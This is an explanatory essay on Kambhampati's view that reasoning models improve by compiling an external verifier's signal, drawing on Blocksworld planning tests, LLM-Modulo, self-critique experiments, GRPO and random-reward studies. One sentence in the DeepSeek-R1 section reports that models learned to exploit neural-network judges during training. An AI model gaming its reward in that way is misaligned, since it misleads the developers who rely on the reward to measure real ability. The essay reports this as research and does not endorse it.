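# Kambhampati's view that reasoning models compile a verifier's signal

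## Why did Kambhampati say that language models cannot plan, and what changed with reasoning models?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improved because their developers trained them on outputs that an external checker had marked right or wrong. He thinks this training moves part of the checker's work into the model, which then produces better guesses without learning to reason.

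*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) sets out the account. Its central idea is that reasoning models mostly retrieve and recombine what they have seen, and Kambhampati was still defending that idea in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026). The idea is older than reasoning models. It comes from experiments his group began in 2022, in which ordinary language models failed at the planning problems they were given.

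A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long stretch of text, made up of "intermediate tokens", before its answer.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. Blocksworld, a standard toy example, involves stacking blocks. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the blue block and an orange one are on the table. The goal is a tower with blue on orange and orange on red. A hand can hold one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down on the table or on another uncovered block. A correct plan has six moves: lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up orange, stack it on red,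 pick up blue, stack it on orange. A plan that starts by picking up blue breaks a rule, because red is on top of it. A subtler mistake is to move red to the table and then put blue straight onto orange. Every move is legal and half the goal now holds, but orange cannot go onto red until blue comes off again. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from such interactions between parts of the goal.

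A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. It is sound if it never passes a wrong one. In Blocksworld, a verifier carries out the moves in order, stops if one breaks a rule, and checks at the end whether the goal holds. Kambhampati's group used an existing program, VAL, for this. Checking a plan takes a single pass through its moves, while finding one may require searching through many sequences of moves.

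In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam (2022) complained that early claims about language models' ability to plan rested mostly on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. The paper introduced a benchmark of formally specified problems modelled on those of the International Planning Competition, and a program can grade every answer. The group's later tests used a Blocksworld set of 600 problems, each with three to five blocks.

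### The 2024 position

Two papers generalized from these results. Kambhampati (2024) made the argument in an essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves.

Part of the case is that a language model spends the same amount of time on each token, however hard the question. Kambhampati and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which someone asks a model to say, yes or no, whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No algorithm can settle every question of that kind, yet the model will give its one-word answer as quickly as it would for a trivial question, so it cannot be working out the inference.

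The argument limits only the computation for a single token, though, and a model that first writes a thousand tokens does roughly a thousand times as much computation. The paper addresses this in a footnote, which says that asking for step-by-step text, or training on it, changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That is true, but makers of reasoning models do this, so the argument needs further support to apply to those models.

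Kambhampati argues that language models do approximate retrieval rather than reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns the exact record that someone stored, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, mixing material from many places in its training text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the result is correct. He traces both the apparent creativity of language models and their fabrications to this mixing. He also distinguishes knowing what actions require and bring about, which language models are good at, from assembling those actions into a sequence that works. He suggests that a chatbot's wedding plan looks fine partly because nobody executes it as written.

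His main evidence is a test with disguised names. The disguised problems, which his group calls Mystery Blocksworld, keep the rules of Blocksworld but change the words, so "pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". A harsher version uses random strings. The prompt still states all the rules. The change does not affect a conventional planning program, but a system that draws on remembered text about stacking blocks loses most of the help that text provided. The planning competition had used the same trick in 1998 to check that its entrants did not depend on particular domains.

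Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that on average about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems and one of the 600 disguised ones. An elaborate prompt that made it track the state after every move raised its score on the disguised problems to 54, or 9%. Results had not changed much by 2024, when GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the plain problems and none of the disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the newer models on the plain problems, solved 59.3% of them but also none of the disguised ones.

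For comparison, 39 of 50 human volunteers (78%) found a valid plan for a plain Blocksworld problem. GPT-4's collapse on the disguised version shows that it depended heavily on familiar names. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that it was matching patterns, since reasoning should survive a change of names. The argument has a gap because the volunteers did not try the disguised version, and people might also do much worse if "feast" meant unstacking a block.

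The group also fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems. The model then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, about 20%. Kambhampati granted in his essay that more data and effort might raise such a score. He thought this would prove little, because fine-tuning converts planning into retrieval, with the model storing and recalling the results of someone else's problem-solving. This is an early version of his later account of reasoning models. It also makes his position hard to refute, because a higher score after training counts by default as better retrieval. Evidence against him has to come from problems on which retrieval should help little, such as the disguised ones he chose himself.

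### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati still saw a use for language models in planning. They guess fluently across a huge range of subjects, so he proposed letting them guess and having something else check the guesses. His framework, LLM-Modulo, is a form of generate-and-test, the old method of proposing candidates and checking each until one passes.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the loop starts with a prompt that states the problem, and the language model returns a plan. A format critic checks that software can read the plan, and other critics then check the constraints, for instance that each flight in an itinerary exists. If any critic rejects the plan, a controller puts the critics' feedback, the original problem and the failed plan into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. For the three blocks above, the feedback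 might be that the first move fails because red is on top of blue. Feedback can also be less detailed (only that the plan is wrong) or more detailed (every error, or a suggested repair). The loop ends when all the critics accept a plan or after a preset number of rounds.

The system outputs only plans that every critic has accepted. If the critics are sound, these plans are therefore correct, at least according to the domain description the critics use, however poor the language model is. Completeness, meaning that the system finds a solution whenever one exists, depends on the model, because the critics can only accept plans that the model proposes.

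The first case study illustrates both points. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems from each of three domains that GPT-4 had failed on its first attempt, and allowed it 15 rounds of feedback from the verifier VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of the problems from Logistics (70%), a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 5 (10%). VAL checked plans just as well there, but GPT-4 rarely produced a correct one. The 82% covers only problems that GPT-4 had initially failed, so it is not an overall score. Kambhampati and colleagues left out this qualification when they cited the figure in 2024.

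The second case study used a travel benchmark in which the model must write an itinerary that respects a budget and other constraints. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran 180 requests with up to ten rounds each, and GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. Later that year, the group raised GPT-4o's rate from 8.3% to 23.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25%. In these later tests the critics were the benchmark's own grading code, so any itinerary the system returned was certain to be graded correct. For the remaining three quarters of the requests, the model did not produce an acceptable itinerary within ten rounds of criticism.

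### Can a language model be its own verifier?

Writing sound critics takes work, and many researchers hoped to do without them by having the model criticise its own answers. They relied on the fact that checking a solution is often computationally easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group thought this irrelevant to language models because it applies to procedures that actually solve or check the problem, and a system that retrieves plausible text is not necessarily better at criticising answers than at producing them.

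Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four sets. Besides the two versions of Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour. In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed an answer, checked it in a separate query and, if it found fault, tried again with the whole history in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound verifier checked the answers and supplied the criticism. In a third, the experimenters gave no criticism and sent GPT-4 the identical question repeatedly until the sound verifier accepted an answer.

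| | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier reports first error | Same question up to 15 times, sound verifier | Same question up to 25 times, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique made results worse in three of the four sets, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate measurement, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans. When correct answers are rejected, the loop discards them and ends on a later, worse one when it runs out of rounds. GPT-4's criticisms were also unreliable. For example, on graph colouring it complained about connections that did not exist. The exception was plain Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only about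 15% of valid plans and self-critique raised its score from 40% to 55%, still far below its score with the sound verifier.

Bare repetition works because each extra try gives the model another chance to be right. If a model has a chance *p* of being right on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, known as pass@*k*. A 5% chance on one try becomes 54% over 15. GPT-4 reached only 28% on the Game of 24, presumably because its chances were uneven, with some problems that it solved occasionally and many that it almost never did. But a correct answer is useful only if someone can pick it out from the others. When Stechly and colleagues dropped the verifier and took the most common of 15 answers, the scores hardly differed from those for a single answer, so most of the gain had come from the verifier.

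They also conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, which seems too strong for Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 reached 60% when the sound verifier's feedback was only "wrong" and 87% when the feedback named the first error, well above its score with 25 repetitions. The conclusion holds for the other three sets.

All of this concerns the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Kambhampati and colleagues had acknowledged that training a model on corrections as well as correct answers might make it a better critic. Developers have since trained language models as verifiers, recently with reinforcement learning, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes. Models without such training still seem to be weak critics. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which used models of GPT-4o's generation, self-refinement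 never beat direct prompting by more than five percentage points.

### The results for o1 and R1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on PlanBench the same month in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM", for large reasoning model, is their term for a reasoning model.) It solved 587 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems, or 97.8%. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved about 62%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version, o1-preview solved 317 problems, or 52.8%, while Llama had solved 5. Valmeekam (2025) added DeepSeek's R1 to the comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*. R1 solved 97% of the plain problems and 42.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

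The gains were smaller on harder or altered problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 23.6% of Blocksworld problems that need 20 or more moves, and 37.3% of the standard set when random strings were used as names. It recognised 27% of unsolvable problems as unsolvable. In other cases it produced an impossible plan, sometimes with an elaborate justification. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, and later models have done better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports one that outscores the best conventional planners.

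The drop on longer problems is the best evidence here for Kambhampati's side. You can easily solve a Blocksworld problem with any number of blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Occasional slips would not explain o1-preview's results, because a model that completes 97.8% of eight-move plans and slips at a constant rate per move would still complete about 89% of forty-move plans. So o1-preview either had no such method or could not follow it for long.

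The Mystery score suggests the opposite. The group itself had disguised the names in these problems to tell planning from retrieval, and the share solved had risen from roughly none to about half. Kambhampati and colleagues called the progress impressive and described the new models as "better generators", with a higher density of correct guesses. Consistent with this, o1 did even better when they replaced the language model with it in an LLM-Modulo loop. But calling the models better generators does not explain why they improved, and Kambhampati's 2024 account of approximate retrieval gave no reason to expect that they would.

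## How would training put a verifier's signal into a model?

Kambhampati argues that developers ran the guess-and-check loop he had recommended for answering questions during training instead. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, but DeepSeek has described how it trained R1, so most of the debate about his account concerns R1.

### Training on checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the simplest form of this method, usually called training with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek took a base model, a language model that has not yet had this further training, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 outputs, each with intermediate tokens followed by an answer. A program compared the answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward if the result was correct.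 It gave another reward of equal weight for placing the intermediate tokens between the required markers, but did not check their content. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then uses the rewards to change the model's weights. It compares each output with the others for the same question by computing an "advantage":

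A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the output's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 outputs follow the format, the format reward cancels out and the advantage depends only on whether each answer is right. If one of the 16 answers is right, the mean accuracy reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the right answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26.

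| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 outputs are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

To make an output more probable, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token in it. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, including those in mistaken steps that precede a correct answer. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities, and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model. The updated model then writes new outputs and the process repeats. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which comes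 to about 5.3 million graded outputs. The share of problems that the model, R1-Zero, solved on a single attempt in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end.

DeepSeek trained the released R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on selected outputs, and finished with a stage that also rewarded outputs for matching human preferences. R1-Zero is a clearer example of Kambhampati's account because almost all of its training signal came from a verifier.

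### A worked example

If a base model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, the pass@*k* formula gives a 0.56 probability that a group of 16 outputs includes at least one success, so the model can learn from a little over half of the groups. If each round of training then triples the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), accuracy rises from 5% to 13.6%, 32.1%, 58.7% and, after four rounds, 81%. Real training is less regular, but the arithmetic shows how quickly small advantages can build up.

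Before training, someone with a verifier would have needed 20 attempts on average to find a correct answer. After training, they need about 1.2. They could also skip the verifier, since the model's first answer is now right 81% of the time, but they would lose the guarantee that the answer they get is correct. An LLM-Modulo system with sound critics returns a correct plan or none at all, while the trained model on its own returns a wrong answer 19% of the time, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

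If the starting success rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, only 1.6% of the groups would contain a success, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. Developers can get around this by including easier problems. If what the model learns on them carries over, it begins to solve some harder ones, which then produce a training signal too.

The signal also runs out when the model gets every answer to a question right. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model on questions of mixed difficulty, with a group of eight outputs for each question. Early on, 26–29% of the groups were all right or all wrong, so the model learned nothing from them. By the end the share was 61–70%, presumably because the model had mastered many of the questions.

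### The compilation account

Kambhampati's 2025 essay, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, calls this process "train time LLM-Modulo". The verifier filters guesses at practice problems and the results change the model, whereas in the original LLM-Modulo the verifier filters guesses at a user's problem.

The essay distinguishes this training from two other ways of improving answers. One is to use more computation at test time, while the model is answering a question. For instance, R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled many answers and took the most common one. The other is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model gets the verifier's signal indirectly, through those outputs, without a verifier checking its own attempts.

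Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) still give this account in *Position*, a conference paper that mainly argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. They write that this kind of training "can be understood as compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". In a footnote, they mention a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generator. This is an odd dictum for a sceptic to cite, because if Minsky was right, a model that has absorbed part of the test has become more intelligent.

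Kambhampati's 2024 essay had already likened fine-tuning to compilation from "System 2" to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking. He also drew a comparison with the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates they asked, but the question now mostly identifies people who have practised on lists of interview questions. On this view, reasoning models have practised on an enormous number of questions with an answer key.

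Kambhampati's view makes three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the improvement comes from the verifier's judgements. The second is that the model gets better at approximate retrieval but still has no general procedure for solving the problems. The third is that the model guesses well only up to an "inference horizon", a length or difficulty of problem beyond which its training no longer helps. More training can extend the horizon, because a model that has learned to solve short problems can solve slightly longer ones often enough to learn from them, but Kambhampati expects there will always be a horizon.

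All of this assumes a base model that sometimes succeeds. Some evidence from the networks' weights suggests that later training builds on what the base model already has. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions or distilled from reasoning models. The further training had scaled the main components of the weight matrices by a nearly uniform factor and rotated them in a coordinated way, leaving most of the structure from pre-training in place. But He and Cao did not study reinforcement learning, and a modest change to the weights can make a large difference to what a network computes. Their finding is consistent with later training depending on the base model, but it is little help in deciding whether the result is retrieval.

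### Is it really reinforcement learning?

Kambhampati's group has also argued that the reinforcement learning in this training is less substantial than it seems. Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a chess game, and much of the difficulty is working out which moves won or lost the game. In the usual set-up for language models, each token is a move and the text so far is the position. A move only adds a token to the text, the only reward comes at the end, and the algorithm gives every token equal credit.

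Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this leaves just one decision. Given a question, the model picks a whole output and gets one reward. This is a contextual bandit, where the question is the context and the possible outputs are the choices, or "arms".

*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) also starts from the bandit view. Its simplest form of training uses one output per question, with a raw reward of 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Wrong outputs then have no weight, so apart from the penalty for drifting, the model just learns to imitate its own verified outputs.

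GRPO also uses the wrong outputs. Samineni and colleagues simplify its objective by dropping the drift penalty and assuming that no update reaches the limit on its size. Leaving aside a factor for length, the change in the weights is then proportional to

the sum over outputs of A × ∇ log P(output | question)

where ∇ log P is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more probable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the same direction for each of its examples, with a weight of 1 instead of A. So GRPO amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own correct outputs while doing the reverse on its incorrect ones.

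To test this, Samineni and colleagues replaced the advantages with equal, fixed weights for right and wrong outputs. They still sampled new outputs at every step and discarded groups in which every output was right or every output was wrong. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies.

| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B |
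|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.7% | 0.1% | 65.3% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Fixed weights, right and wrong outputs | 76.4% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Right outputs only | 75.0% | 53.6% | – |

The methods scored almost the same on GSM8K. It is also a weak test, because the smaller model reached 76.0% even when the researchers trained it only to avoid its wrong outputs. A model that improves that much without imitating any correct solutions could probably do most of the mathematics already. Countdown is more informative. GRPO beat the fixed weights there by 5.5 points and beat training on right outputs alone by 18. On a still smaller model, however, training on right outputs alone did best.

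I would not read as much into the equivalence as the title suggests.

The filtered method still samples from the current model at every step and learns from failures, as reinforcement learning does and ordinary fine-tuning does not. The experiment shows that the exact weighting matters little, at least on easier problems.

Chaudhry compared training with and without fresh sampling. The task was to take a range of whole numbers, apply steps such as keeping the primes or reversing the digits, and count or add up what remained. For training without fresh sampling, the base model wrote 192 outputs per question, a program kept the correct ones, and Chaudhry fine-tuned the model on that fixed collection. Chaudhry also trained the same base model with GRPO, using the same questions and checker. The base model scored 67.3%. Fine-tuning on the fixed collection gave between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending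 on the choice of questions, and GRPO gave between 74.3% and 78.8%.

Drawing new samples three times during fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on one set of questions. Chaudhry points out that this does not contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose method draws new samples at every step. The comparison is also a little unfair to fine-tuning, because most of the fixed collection came from easy questions. Still, the same verifier produced very different gains depending on whether it judged the model's latest attempts or old ones.

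The same experiments support the claim that the improvement comes from the verifier. When Chaudhry rewarded outputs at random, accuracy fell to 47.7%. Accuracy was 63.7% when he rewarded any output that stated an answer, right or wrong, and 78.7% when he rewarded only correct answers. These are single runs on one task, and Samineni and colleagues cite work in which random rewards improved some Qwen models, so the result may not hold everywhere.

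### Why the outputs get longer

R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. Samineni and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, which is that training discourages long wrong outputs less than short ones. The version of GRPO they analyse divides an output's advantage by its length. If one output in 16 is correct, a wrong output of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0026 per token, and a wrong output of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. In their Countdown runs, wrong outputs became much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly.

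Dividing by length cannot fully explain why outputs grow. The formula in DeepSeek's paper does not divide by length, and Chaudhry's GRPO runs also avoided dividing each output's advantage by its own length. Outputs still grew in Chaudhry's runs, even though any output that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens scored zero. With questions of mixed difficulty, the share of test outputs cut off at the limit rose from 4.3% to 8.7%. Outputs may grow because longer ones help the model reach correct answers, but growing length is poor evidence of better reasoning when the training formula alone can cause it.

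### Does compilation produce retrieval?

Even if the verifier were responsible for the whole improvement, that would not show that the model is retrieving answers. A compiled sorting program, unlike a table of stored answers, can sort lists that nobody has sorted before. Kambhampati uses "compilation" in a sense closer to the table, and he needs a further argument for that choice.

The bandit analysis does not supply one. It describes how the reward reaches the model, and a single "arm" may be a ten-thousand-token output containing a long search. DeepSeek concludes from the same training that the model learned better reasoning strategies because nobody prescribed any.

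Blocksworld shows how a verifier might favour a general procedure. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, giving roughly 3.5 quadrillion pairs of start and goal. No model can store a plan for each pair, so a model that did well across all of them would have to use something the problems share. Suppose some of a base model's outputs follow the simple method of unstacking everything first, while others adapt a remembered plan from a similar-looking problem. The verifier passes any plan that works. Over a large and varied set of problems, the simple method works more often, so it receives more reward and becomes more common.

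By the same reasoning, training can fail to produce a general procedure. If the practice problems never have more than five blocks, a shortcut that fails at six still earns full reward. If there are few problems and the model sees them repeatedly, memorized answers may earn as much reward as a general method. What the model learns depends on the variety of the problems and what the base model can propose, as well as on the verifier's signal. The 2025 essay left open whether reasoning models go beyond retrieval.

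Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". In his 2024 essay, Kambhampati wrote that finding approximate shortcuts counts as reasoning only if one can also establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. By that standard, a model that can't guarantee its answers are correct is not reasoning, however general its method, and neither are people in much of what they do every day. A more interesting question, which experiments can address, is whether the model has a method that works on problems unlike those it practised on.

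An inference horizon alone does not show whether a model has learned a general method or relies on retrieval. A model that follows a perfectly general method but makes errors on 1% of its steps would complete a 69-step problem about half the time and rarely finish one of 500 steps. If further training cut the error rate to 0.1%, it would complete a 693-step problem about half the time. Its horizon would therefore grow with training, just as Kambhampati's account predicts for retrieval. But occasional errors make accuracy decline steadily with problem length, while a shortcut that fits only the practice problems should fail abruptly just beyond them. Kambhampati would find it hard to explain a model that had practised on towers of up to five blocks and could then build towers of fifty.

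## Do the results of training and the newest models fit the account?

If training compiles a verifier's signal, as Kambhampati says, it should mostly make a model produce more often what its base model already produced occasionally. Someone who samples the base model many times and checks every answer should then solve about as many problems as the trained model can. Researchers test this by comparing the two models' pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Kambhampati's account gains support if the base model catches up at large *k*, and loses support if the trained model keeps solving problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

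### Does training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single try, but after tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In a training run by the group itself, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

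A trained model can fall behind in this way because training concentrates its guesses. A base model might solve one problem on 30% of tries and another on 2%. It averages 16% on a single try, but with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, the single-try average rises to 47.5%, but the model will never solve the second problem, however many tries it gets.

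*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) notes that a base model may reach a correct answer through wrong steps, which would inflate its pass@*k*. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

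This is good evidence that much of the ability comes from the base model, but it isn't evidence that the ability is retrieval, because the base model may have learned something more general from its training text. Yue and colleagues credit base models with strong reasoning ability.

Pass@*k* is also a poor guide to long problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so the problem would almost certainly look unsolvable in a test with 1,024 tries. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate to 99% per step, the model would solve the problem 82% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Kambhampati's account allows for this, since he expects training to extend the inference horizon. A trained model that beats its base at large *k* would refute the idea that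 training only sharpens existing guesses, but the trained model could still have a horizon further out.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found both effects in one training run. Their base model had a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model Yue and colleagues tested. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single try kept climbing. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening". The early rise counts against the view that training never widens what a model can solve. Some of it may have come from the model learning to write out its steps, which it rarely did before training, rather than from learning new mathematics.

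The base model still mattered a great deal. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached only 71.7% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot supply concepts or proof techniques that are absent from pre-training. Their conclusion is close to Kambhampati's view, but it is an inference they did not test.

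Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, whereas one might expect mistakes to become easier to detect if the model were absorbing a checker.

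I don't think this is strong evidence against compilation. The model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so it learned little that could be traced. The classifiers in the best layer also scored about 0.98 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they had almost no room to improve.

The idea that ordinary models catch up holds less well on puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens. By making more attempts, the ordinary models did about as well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the reasoning models stayed ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. However, the ordinary models were not base models, and one was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched off.

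### Does the verifier's signal do the work?

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that were less informative than a verifier's or wrong. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
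| Most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Training with random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that training with correct rewards did. This is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's claim that the improvement comes from the verifier's judgements.

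The effect was much weaker with other models and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Without the limit, random rewards should cancel out, because each output is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. Suppose the limit is 20% of a token's current probability. A token with probability 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore restrains decreases in the token's probability but not increases, so over many random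 updates, behaviors that are already common become more common.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its solutions without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Spurious rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. But this increase cannot explain all of the improvement. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, which is about half the gain from the coin toss.

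*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to test questions in its training text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that any claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. Some of the gain may only make up for a low starting score.

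Leaked questions cannot explain everything, because random rewards sometimes help on new problems too. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B on identical outputs with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had also seen a small amount of more selective, task-focused text. When the outputs were written by the later version, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they were written by the earlier version, the later one gained an average of only 4.5 points, but in its best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. The difference in gains between the two versions must come from what each had already learned.

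The cause is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the outputs are. In all the explanations, though, the gains come from something the model had before training.

That weakens one part of Kambhampati's account and supports another. Some published gains, especially for Qwen on older benchmarks, needed no verifier, so they are not evidence that a verifier's signal entered the model. But a model that improves when rewarded at random must be using what it already had, as his idea of retrieval suggests. On new problems, the verifier usually mattered. In Chaudhry's runs, for instance, correct rewards raised accuracy and random ones lowered it.

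### How far does the ability reach?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that the horizon in planning has moved much further out since o1-preview. Kambhampati never claimed that the horizon was fixed, so progress alone does not refute him. How models fail is more informative, since gradual failure would suggest occasional slips, while abrupt failure would suggest a shortcut.

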